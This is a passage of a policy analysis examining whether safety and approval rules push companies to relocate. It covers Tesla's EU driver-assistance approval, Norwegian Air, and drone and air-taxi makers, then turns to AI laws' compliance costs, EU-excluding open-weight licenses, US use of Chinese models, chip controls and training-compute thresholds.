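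The emails Reuters obtained show a regulator under pressure from its client. In November 2024 a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leaders would judge the regulator's "goodwill" by whether tests began that month. When RDW charged €365,000 for five months of work, Tesla withheld payment until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later an RDW employee asked Tesla to suggest how the regulator could reduce its effort (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). RDW also offered to monitor some tests remotely instead of sending an inspector.

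That bill was trivial for Tesla, but the same five months would have cost a startup with €5 million in revenue more than 7% of that revenue. The startup also probably couldn't have bargained with the examiner.

Five experts who read the correspondence for Reuters questioned RDW's impartiality, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine and doesn't affect its independence. Outsiders can't easily check this because RDW has refused to publish its test results or explain how it measured safety. RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April but only "at least as safe" in June, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*.

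Other governments were harder to convince. According to Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*, Nordic officials asked how the system would handle icy roads and moose, although a Danish regulator praised its driving in Copenhagen's rush hour. The European Transport Safety Council, an advocacy group, objected in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appeared to go beyond even the looser international rules then being prepared. France said in July that it would not approve the system as it stood.

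Tesla made several concessions. It cut the amount by which its software let drivers exceed the speed limit from up to 50% to 10%, tightened driver monitoring, and renamed Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving. On 4 December 2026 France announced that it would vote in favor, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The vote is due on 15 December.

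Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already granted. France and Germany have about a third of the population between them, so if both objected, Tesla would need the support of nearly every other country. Tesla could choose its first examiner but couldn't avoid the strict ones. Before the diesel scandal, ordinary type approvals didn't require such a vote.

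### Norwegian Air's Irish airline

A shipowner can register a vessel under a "flag of convenience", the flag of a country where neither the owner nor the crew lives, usually for lower taxes and cheaper crews. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Ports responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves and detaining dangerous ones. European ports also publish rankings of flags and inspect ships from badly ranked countries more often. Some of the largest open registries now rank well, because a bad record would delay their customers' ships in port.

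In 2013 the low-cost airline Norwegian Air Shuttle set up a subsidiary in Dublin to fly long-haul routes. The parent had revenue of roughly $2.6 billion, much less than the American airlines it wanted to compete with. Pilots' unions and several of those airlines called the Irish company a flag of convenience and asked the US government to keep it out.

Their argument about labor had some merit. Norwegian used crews based in Bangkok and hired through an agency in Singapore, and Norway's immigration and employment rules made it hard to use such crews on aircraft registered in Norway. The company gave another reason for choosing Ireland. Norway isn't an EU member, and an airline licensed in Ireland could use the EU's air traffic agreements with other countries.

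The safety complaint was much weaker. Ireland and Norway both apply the EU's aviation safety rules, so Norwegian would not have escaped a safety standard by changing registers. Opponents argued that Irish inspectors would struggle to supervise crews based in Asia, but US officials found no safety reason to refuse the airline. They also concluded that the labor clause in the US-EU aviation treaty gave them no separate right to do so. The Transportation Department issued the permit in December 2016, three years after Norwegian applied.

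The parent airline flew to the United States throughout, under its Norwegian permit. It ended all its long-haul flights in January 2021, during the pandemic, and closed the Irish subsidiary. The incumbents had failed to stop a cheaper rival, but they had delayed its plans for three years, partly by objecting that the move was an escape from safety rules.

### Moving the company

None of these companies moved its headquarters to escape the rule in question. Tesla came closest, when Elon Musk threatened in May 2020 to move its headquarters out of California because a county health order had closed the company's factory there. The factory reopened within days. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in December 2021, long after the order had ended, when its annual revenue was $54 billion. Musk cited housing costs and long commutes, and Texas has no personal income tax. Tesla kept the California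 factory and opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023.

Makers of electric air taxis are a better test of whether small firms leave, because they need a type certificate before they can carry paying passengers. In October 2023 China's aviation authority issued the first type certificate for a pilotless passenger air taxi to EHang, a Guangzhou company with about $16 million in revenue that year. EHang didn't move, but it benefited from having a regulator at home that was willing to certify its aircraft.

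Two California companies, Joby and Archer, arranged to launch early air taxi services in the United Arab Emirates while they waited for FAA certification. Both had almost no revenue, though each had raised more than $1 billion. Faster approval was one attraction, but Dubai also gave Joby exclusive rights to operate air taxis for six years, and Abu Dhabi offered Archer financial support. Both companies kept their headquarters and factories in the United States and continued to seek FAA certification, because approval in the Emirates doesn't allow them to carry passengers in New York or Los Angeles.

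In September 2025 the U.S. Transportation Department responded to the competition by launching a program to let air taxis fly in selected places before the FAA had finished certifying them. The program is limited to pilot projects and doesn't remove the need for a type certificate.

The German companies Lilium and Volocopter filed for insolvency in late 2024, before European regulators had certified their aircraft. Both also had hard engineering left to do, so certification was not their only problem. But their cases show why counting relocations can miss the harm to small companies. Moving costs money, and a startup that runs out of it during a long approval process closes without relocating.

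### Were the movers small?

| Company | Size at the time | Rule it avoided or eased | What moved | What it did later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | $6.5 billion revenue | California testing permit | 16 test cars | Took the permit within three months |
| Tesla, robotaxis | About $95 billion revenue | California permits for driverless service | First launch | Runs a service with drivers in California |
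| Amazon | $107 billion revenue | FAA limits on drone tests | Test flights | Began US deliveries in 2022 |
| Google (Wing) | $66 billion revenue | FAA limits on drone tests | Test flights, first service | Began US deliveries in 2019 |
| Zipline | About $40 million raised | FAA limits on drone delivery | First service | Began US deliveries in 2020 |
| BMW, Opel, Mazda | Large carmakers | None clearly; possibly stricter examiners | Some approvals | Sold throughout the EU |
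| Tesla, driver assistance | About $95 billion revenue | EU limits on hands-free driving | Nothing | Awaits an EU vote |
| Norwegian | $2.6 billion revenue | Norwegian labor and immigration rules | Aircraft register | Closed the Irish airline in 2021 |
| Joby, Archer | Almost no revenue | Wait for FAA certification | First planned service | Still seeking FAA approval |

Three of these eleven companies had little or no revenue, and of those three, only Zipline was also short of money compared with its rivals. Every company already selling in the market with the stricter rule kept selling there, and the others either entered it later or are still trying to. It is hard to say that the rule was the main reason for the choice, except for the drone companies and possibly the air taxi makers.

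The small number of startups is partly to be expected, since moving takes money. Jurisdiction shopping seems to be an option mainly for large companies, which can also run tests in several countries at once and pay lawyers to compare authorities.

Regulators competed for these companies, with mixed effects on standards. Arizona and Texas began with almost no requirements and then added some. The EU's approval authorities let standards fall for years, and the EU responded with a common road test and central powers. The FAA loosened its drone rules after companies had gone abroad, although the new rules still require approvals for larger operators. Competition was most harmful where one authority's approval was valid everywhere and nobody checked its work.

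This sample is skewed too, because even an empty threat to leave, such as George Hotz's message from Shenzhen, gets more attention than a company that obeys a rule and stays. The Uber dispute is unusual because the number that stayed is known. Twenty other companies were testing in California under the permit that Uber refused, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Fleet to Arizona* (2016). They included startups far smaller than Uber, such as Zoox and Drive.ai. So one company in 21 left, and it was one of the richest. But a $150 permit is a mild rule, and the count leaves out anyone who chose another state from the start or never founded a company.

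## How AI developers have responded to AI rules so far

AI developers have had little time to react to safety laws. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers' actions since then are better evidence than their statements while legislators were writing the rules.

### What the laws might cost

The most quoted cost figures for AI regulation are for "high-risk" systems, the EU AI Act's category for uses such as sorting job applications or judging who gets a loan, not for frontier models. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Brussels think tank Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies estimated that a company would spend €29,277 to make one such system comply. They assumed the system cost €170,000 to build, so compliance would add 17%. A company with no quality management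 system, meaning documented procedures for designing and checking its products, would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank critical of much technology regulation, used these numbers to predict that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS researchers replied that it had misused their figures. The 17% figure applied only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work, and only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of AI applications. If a tenth of AI spending goes to such systems, a 17% cost on them adds 1.7% to total AI spending. The Commission estimated the cost for a typical system at €6,000 to €7,000.

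CEPS was right about the total, but the cost of a quality management system matters more to a small firm. The Center for Data Innovation calculated that a company with €10 million in revenue might pay up to €400,000 in the first year. Many established firms, such as makers of medical devices, already have a quality management system, while a new startup probably doesn't. These figures support the critics' first claim for startups that build high-risk systems, but they are still forecasts because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

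The cost of writing a safety framework doesn't grow with the cost of training, so applying the 17% to frontier models would be a mistake. As a rough estimate, suppose complying with SB 53 takes ten full-time employees at $400,000 each and $1 million of outside legal work, for a total of $5 million a year. If a developer also pays for outside evaluations, as Illinois requires, at $1 million each for four models, the total is $9 million.

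| Rule | Assumed cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties, no existing compliance | €29,277 per system | 17% of the system's cost |
| EU high-risk duties, typical system | €6,000–7,000 per system | About 4% of the system's cost |
| EU high-risk duties with a new quality management system | Up to €400,000 in the first year | 4% of €10 million revenue |
| SB 53, smallest covered developer | $5 million a year | 1% of $500 million revenue |
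| SB 53, developer spending $10 billion | $5 million a year | 0.05% of spending |
| SB 53 and Illinois SB 315, developer spending $10 billion | $9 million a year | 0.09% of spending |

The inputs to the cost estimates for the state laws are guesses, but the uncertainty matters mainly for companies close to the revenue threshold. If the true cost were ten times higher, the developer spending $10 billion would still pay less than 1% of its budget. A developer with just over $500 million in revenue would pay 18% of its revenue, which could decide whether it trains a frontier model at all.

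Complying with the rules adds less cost for companies that would do the work anyway. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who compared companies' published safety frameworks with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and found substantial overlap. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI has described how its existing safety and security work fits the code. A new competitor without such practices would have to pay for all of the work.

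The EU's basic duties have no revenue exemption, so they apply to much smaller developers. If one employee earning €100,000 a year spends six months on the documentation and copyright policy, the work costs €50,000, or 2.5% of the budget of a startup spending €2 million. On these assumptions, a light rule without an exemption costs a small startup proportionally more than SB 53 costs the smallest company it covers.

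### Who signed the EU code

The EU code is voluntary, but developers that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were among the first to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code went far beyond the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signers could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Refusing didn't force Meta out of the European market, but the company has to show that it complies with the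 law in some other way.

In early July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined the heads of dozens of European companies in asking the EU to pause the act for two years. Mistral still signed the code, and two months later it raised €1.7 billion. Black Forest Labs, a German startup that makes image models, also signed, and it raised $300 million that December. Signing evidently didn't deter investors from backing either company, although both were among Europe's most sought-after startups and could afford lawyers.

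Less is known about the smallest signers. An early version of the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page has 28 full signers besides xAI, and a later Commission list has 21. The later list omits eight little-known organizations, such as Accexible and Lawise, and adds one. Companies may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Some may have found the code too much work, but others may have realized that they don't make a general-purpose model and never needed to sign. Several small European developers stayed, including Pleias and LINAGORA, two French companies that publish open models. No Chinese developer is on either list.

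The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the "simple" requests were less simple than their title suggested. The office expects developers to have checked whether their models are covered, drafted the documents and appointed a representative. It asked developers of the most advanced models additional questions. Mätzler founded a firm that represents AI developers in dealings with regulators, so he profits when they need help, but he has seen the process firsthand. Answering the basic questions is largely another fixed cost for developers.

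### Products that reached Europe late

Some companies temporarily withheld products from the EU, which is different from relocating. The best-known delays came before the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect.

| Product | Approximate delay in the EU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | 4 months | The Irish privacy regulator wanted more information |
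| Meta AI assistant, 2023–2025 | 18 months | A dispute over training on Europeans' public posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024–2025 | 5 months | Apple cited EU competition rules |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator, 2024–2025 | Under 3 months | Unspecified regulatory compliance |

Three of the four delays had more to do with privacy or competition law than with AI safety. The fourth, Sora, was also late in Britain, which had left the EU and had no equivalent of the AI Act. Companies may have held products back partly in anticipation of the act, but they released them months later. The delays show that European regulation as a whole can slow a launch. They provide little evidence about frontier safety duties, or about small developers, since all four companies were very large.

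### Open-weight licenses that exclude Europeans

Meta went further and withheld some open-weight models from the EU. In 2024 it said it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles both images and text, "but not in the EU due to the unpredictable nature" of regulation there, as quoted in ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Meta's 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also does not grant people who live in the EU or companies based there any rights to the multimodal models.

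ITPro's headline attributes Meta's exclusion of European users to privacy regulation, while The Decoder reports that Meta cited uncertainty about the AI Act when it released Llama 4. Privacy law better explains the first exclusion. In July 2024, Meta let Europeans use the text-only Llama 3.1, whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well above the threshold for the AI Act's strictest duties. Two months later, it withheld a far smaller model that could read images. A company trying to avoid the act's safety duties would have withheld the larger model and released the smaller one. Meta had also been in a dispute with European regulators over training its models on users' posts and photos.

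The restriction doesn't apply to people who use a finished product. A company in Texas can build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in France, but a French startup can't build the same app. Meta says an EU resident employed directly by a non-EU company may use the multimodal models for work, but that person would lose the right by quitting to found a company in Lyon. The restriction therefore hurts European startups more than European consumers, and it stems from duties or risks that Meta faces.

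Tencent (2025) excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from its license for a model that generates 3D objects. It did the same that September for an image generator, Hunyuan Image 3.0. The AI Act can't fully explain these exclusions. Britain has no frontier AI law, and the EU's guidelines for general-purpose models are aimed at models that produce language, images or video, which probably leaves out the 3D model. Tencent may have worried about privacy or copyright claims, or just wanted to avoid legal work in places where it earned nothing from the models.

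With licenses like these, an open developer can easily avoid a market-access rule. Under the EU's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, another company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the model developer's duties. That company may be much smaller than Meta or Tencent and know far less about how the model was trained. Anyone in Europe can still download the weights, so the exclusion mainly stops companies that read and follow the license, and does little to keep a dangerous model away from someone who intends to misuse it.

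### Developers in California and New York

OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence that they find California's SB 53 tolerable, because the law would still apply to them if they moved away but kept serving Californians. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, and it covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state.

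The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California. The reason was the state attorney general's review of the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business, not SB 53. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, and in October, after Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, it committed to staying.

A simple count of departures could also wrongly suggest that xAI left because of SB 53. SpaceX, which is based in Texas, bought xAI in February 2026, about four months after Newsom signed the law. But Elon Musk controlled both companies and had supported a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, so the law is an unlikely reason for the deal.

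### Why American companies use Chinese models

The strongest version of the offshore argument is that rules drive customers, rather than developers, to foreign suppliers. US companies have started to use Chinese open-weight models.

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee jointly reported that both startups and Fortune 500 companies have adopted Chinese AI models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including one behind an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot.

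Adoption of Chinese models seems to be broad. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over the previous year. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in an independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads only roughly measure use, because a company may download a model many times or download it once and run it for years.

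In their second finding, the committees attribute the adoption to cost, customization and performance close to the frontier, and add that no American open-weight model offers the price and performance customers want. The companies give similar reasons. In October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap" in an interview quoted by the newsletter Memorandum. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, moved many of his daily tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K3 within days of its release, according to AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). He compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)).

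Safety rules can't explain a price gap that large. Suppose an American developer charges $1,000 for work that a cheap model does for $20. If compliance costs the developer 1% of revenue, abolishing the rules would let it charge $990, which is still $970 more than the cheap model.

American safety laws also don't stop anyone from publishing a comparable model. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, judging by its published size and training data. That is about a thirtieth of the California and New York threshold, so an American company could publish such a model without taking on any of the laws' main duties. If a model were above the threshold, SB 53 would require its developer to publish safety plans, but the developer could still release the weights.

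American companies have other reasons to hold back from open release. Techstrong.it, a trade site, cites commercial pressure and safety concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and would compete with themselves by giving equally good ones away. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source because of new safety concerns. The law didn't require that caution. Fear of future laws or lawsuits may have contributed to it, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

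Some of the Chinese price advantage comes from government money. The House committees say leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidized computing. The committees also accuse these developers of using fake accounts to copy the abilities of American models. If these claims are true, American developers would struggle to match Chinese prices even under identical safety rules.

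The US government gave customers a reason to prefer downloaded models in June 2026, when it blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Customers outside the United States learned that they could lose access to a closed American model overnight, which can't happen with downloaded weights. But the block was an export control, and it doesn't explain why Airbnb was already using Qwen in 2025.

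American companies can use Chinese models without sending work or money to China. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and neither it nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere started with Moonshot's model and trained it further to make its own product. Chinese weights give startups a starting point that would otherwise cost them many millions of dollars, so small American developers benefit. But the United States loses influence over the base models, and its largest developers lose some sales.

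Competition from Chinese models has already lowered American prices. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and that Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. This competition makes it harder for incumbents to profit from rules that raise their competitors' costs, because many customers could switch to a free model.

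The committees' proposed response could burden small developers more than the frontier laws do. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A startup that had built its product on Qwen would have to replace the model before selling to a contractor for federal work. DoorDash, a large company, estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, though it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

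The committees have a real security concern. They report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that someone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. This weakens the case for strict duties on American open-weight models of similar ability, because an attacker could download the Chinese one instead. That reasoning doesn't apply to rules on models more dangerous than any already available.

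### Computing that moved abroad

Chinese developers have shown that AI work can cross borders quickly. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, including those used to train frontier models. For years, the rules generally left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips in other countries.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in their suitcase. They were going to a data center where their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips, was an exception and trained in China.

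Chinese developers had a lot to gain from moving their computing abroad, because they might otherwise fall behind their competitors for lack of chips. A developer that rented servers in Malaysia could still keep its researchers in Beijing and sell to the same customers.

Some developers also learned to do more with fewer chips. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that US chip restrictions gave Chinese companies a strong incentive to make their models efficient, and cite DeepSeek as an example. If they are right, US policy helped create the cheap models that American companies now use, though that policy was a chip restriction and not a safety rule.

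A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips overseas without a license. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for such chips when they are used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement now depends on who the customer is rather than where the data center is. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely. The rule is a few weeks old, so its effect on where Chinese companies train their models is still unknown.

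The United States uses export controls on these chips to slow Chinese AI, so Moonshot can't earn the right to buy them by testing its models more thoroughly. Under a safety rule such as SB 53, by contrast, a covered developer can keep working once it has published its framework and met its reporting duties. Training in Malaysia wouldn't free it from those duties, because they don't depend on where the servers are.

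A ban on training models above a certain size, or a training license that took a year to obtain, would resemble the chip controls more closely than other safety rules do. Chinese developers' response to those controls suggests that large developers would rent servers abroad within months, unless the rule also covered models trained there.

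## Who compute thresholds catch

A developer that a safety law doesn't cover has no compliance costs under it and no reason to move abroad to avoid it. Most of the AI laws and bills cover developers based on how much computation they used to train a model, usually combined with a test of revenue or spending. Whether a startup is exempt depends on the details of these tests, and several of the tests work differently from how supporters and critics describe them.

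### Counting the operations

Training computation is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

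Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens works out to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistakenly counting all the parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25, just under the threshold in California and New York.

Reinforcement learning adds to the total. In this stage the model writes answers and the developer trains it on the good ones. Writing a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the 100-billion-parameter model wrote and learned from five trillion tokens, it would need another 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

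The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the computation used in the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications. It doesn't mention computation used to generate training data with a different model. A developer could run a large model for months to produce training data for a smaller one and perhaps report only the smaller model's training. French employers near the 50-worker limit had similar freedom to choose what they declared.

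### What 10^25 and 10^26 cost

Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that a developer gets 40% of the theoretical speed. At that rate and an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the costs are as follows.

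| Training run | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $17 million | $9 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $170 million | $87 million |

An 8-bit operation counts the same toward a legal threshold as a higher-precision one, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can reach the threshold for half the money. Newer chips reduce the cost further.

Anthropic's disclosure about its Sonnet 3.7 model fits this estimate. The company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Willison (2025), that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That would pay for a few times 10^25 FLOP.

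A well-funded startup can therefore afford a training run of 10^25 operations. Black Forest Labs, which raised $300 million in December 2025, could pay for one with about 6% of that money. A run of 10^26 would take more than half of it at 16-bit precision, not counting salaries, experiments and failed attempts. So a 10^25 threshold alone would not limit a law to giant companies, and a startup that has raised a billion dollars could afford even a 10^26 run.

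### The tests in the laws and bills

Developers rarely publish their training computation, so the names below are inferences from outside estimates and from the companies' size.

| Rule | Training computation | Size of company | Who it probably covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Above 10^25 | No test | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | Above 10^26 | No test | The largest developers, and any startup that trains a model this large |
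| California SB 53, large frontier developers | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, probably Meta |
| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | The same companies |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Above 10^26 | No test | As in SB 53's wider group |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Above 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months | The same large companies, and heavily funded startups with some sales |
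| FRONTIER Act, very large | Above 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in 36 months | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, probably Meta |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Above 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion of AI research spending a year | The same companies, and others such as Alibaba if the law reaches them |

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the California and New York laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists them as closely related statutes that the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace.

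In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to California's SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million. The committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), attributes this and several other changes to opponents' concerns. Legislators also excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has to publish a short report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents.

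The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for "large" companies is $50 million over 36 months, which averages less than $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's figure. The $1 billion spending test keeps ordinary startups out. But a company has to meet both tests, so one that spends $5 billion and sells nothing never becomes "large". Safe Superintelligence, a startup, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. Anthropic (2026) would require only one of the two tests, so its proposal would cover a company like that once it spent more than $1 billion a year. Appenzeller and Perault, who want thresholds based on revenue, object to this kind of test.

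The laws also treat sudden growth differently. Suppose a developer with no revenue in 2027 earns $2 billion in 2028. Under SB 53 it becomes a large developer in January 2029, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Under the FRONTIER Act the government would recalculate on the first of every month, so it could become a large developer early in 2028. ValuJet's rapid growth before its 1996 crash suggests a year's delay can matter.

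Both laws count affiliates' revenue, so xAI's total includes what its owner, SpaceX, earns from rockets and satellites. This stops a big company from avoiding the rules by putting its models in a small subsidiary, but a ten-person lab also loses its exemption when a large company buys it. Anthropic's proposal counts only revenue from AI.

### Startups that modify someone else's model

A badly drafted definition could make small developers that build on open-weight models, such as Nous Research, responsible for all the computation that went into the original model.

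Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.3 × 10^25, which would cost about $22 million at the 16-bit price above. Hardly any startup that adapts a very large model would spend that much. If the company can't find out how much computation the original used, the limit is a third of the legal threshold instead.

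SB 53's definition of a frontier developer protects startups that fine-tune another company's model. It requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, and someone who spends $50,000 on fine-tuning hasn't used that much.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't repeat that phrase. It covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, and it counts the original run together with any modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A court could read this as equivalent to California's rule. But the court could also add a startup's small modification to the original developer's 10^26 operations and conclude that the startup trained a frontier model. The startup would then have to file reports, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Congress could remove the risk by copying California's wording, and open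 developers would gain more from that than from another increase in the revenue test.

### Would Anthropic's bill reach startups?

In October, Sacks warned in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced that the bill Anthropic was circulating would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundred times below the leading models and would burden smaller firms and independent developers.

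Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow from the 10^25 threshold alone. Anthropic's June proposal uses the same threshold but adds the revenue or spending test. Under it, a startup with $40 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending is exempt no matter how large a model it trains. The revenue figure rises with inflation and doesn't fall when chips get cheaper, so a startup wouldn't become covered just because training at 10^25 had become affordable. If the October bill has the same two-part test, Sacks is wrong about most startups. Without that test he would be right, because $17 million of computing is a normal expense for a venture-backed AI company.

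Even the two-part test would cover some companies called startups. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025. Anthropic's proposal would cover it if the total training compute for its Moonshot-based model exceeded 10^25 operations. A company with that much revenue can afford the paperwork. It might still be the wrong company to regulate if its model only writes code and another developer's larger model does that better, but a model that writes code very well may also be good at cyberattacks.

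### Leading models below the threshold

Sacks's other premise, that leading models take around 10^27 FLOP to train, lost much of its support four days after he spoke. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

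There may be exceptions. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov wrote that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more compute, and he considered 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. The commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* had suggested about 10^27 for Mythos. But Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, so these guesses may be too high.

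Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 as long as it has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, but the law requires reports on individual models only for frontier models. Anthropic could release a record-setting model that took 8 × 10^25 operations without having to report on it to California. A competitor that kept every training run below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53. Kaplan thinks such a company might stay at the frontier even with no limit on the pace of its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Much of it now goes into experiments and training data, which aren't included in the total for one model.

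Anthropic has an interest here, because it has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25. But it also disclosed that the current threshold doesn't cover its own models, an awkward fact to volunteer if it only wanted to burden competitors.

### How fast the threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Work by Ho and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. The time for an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP to need only 10^25 is then

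log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

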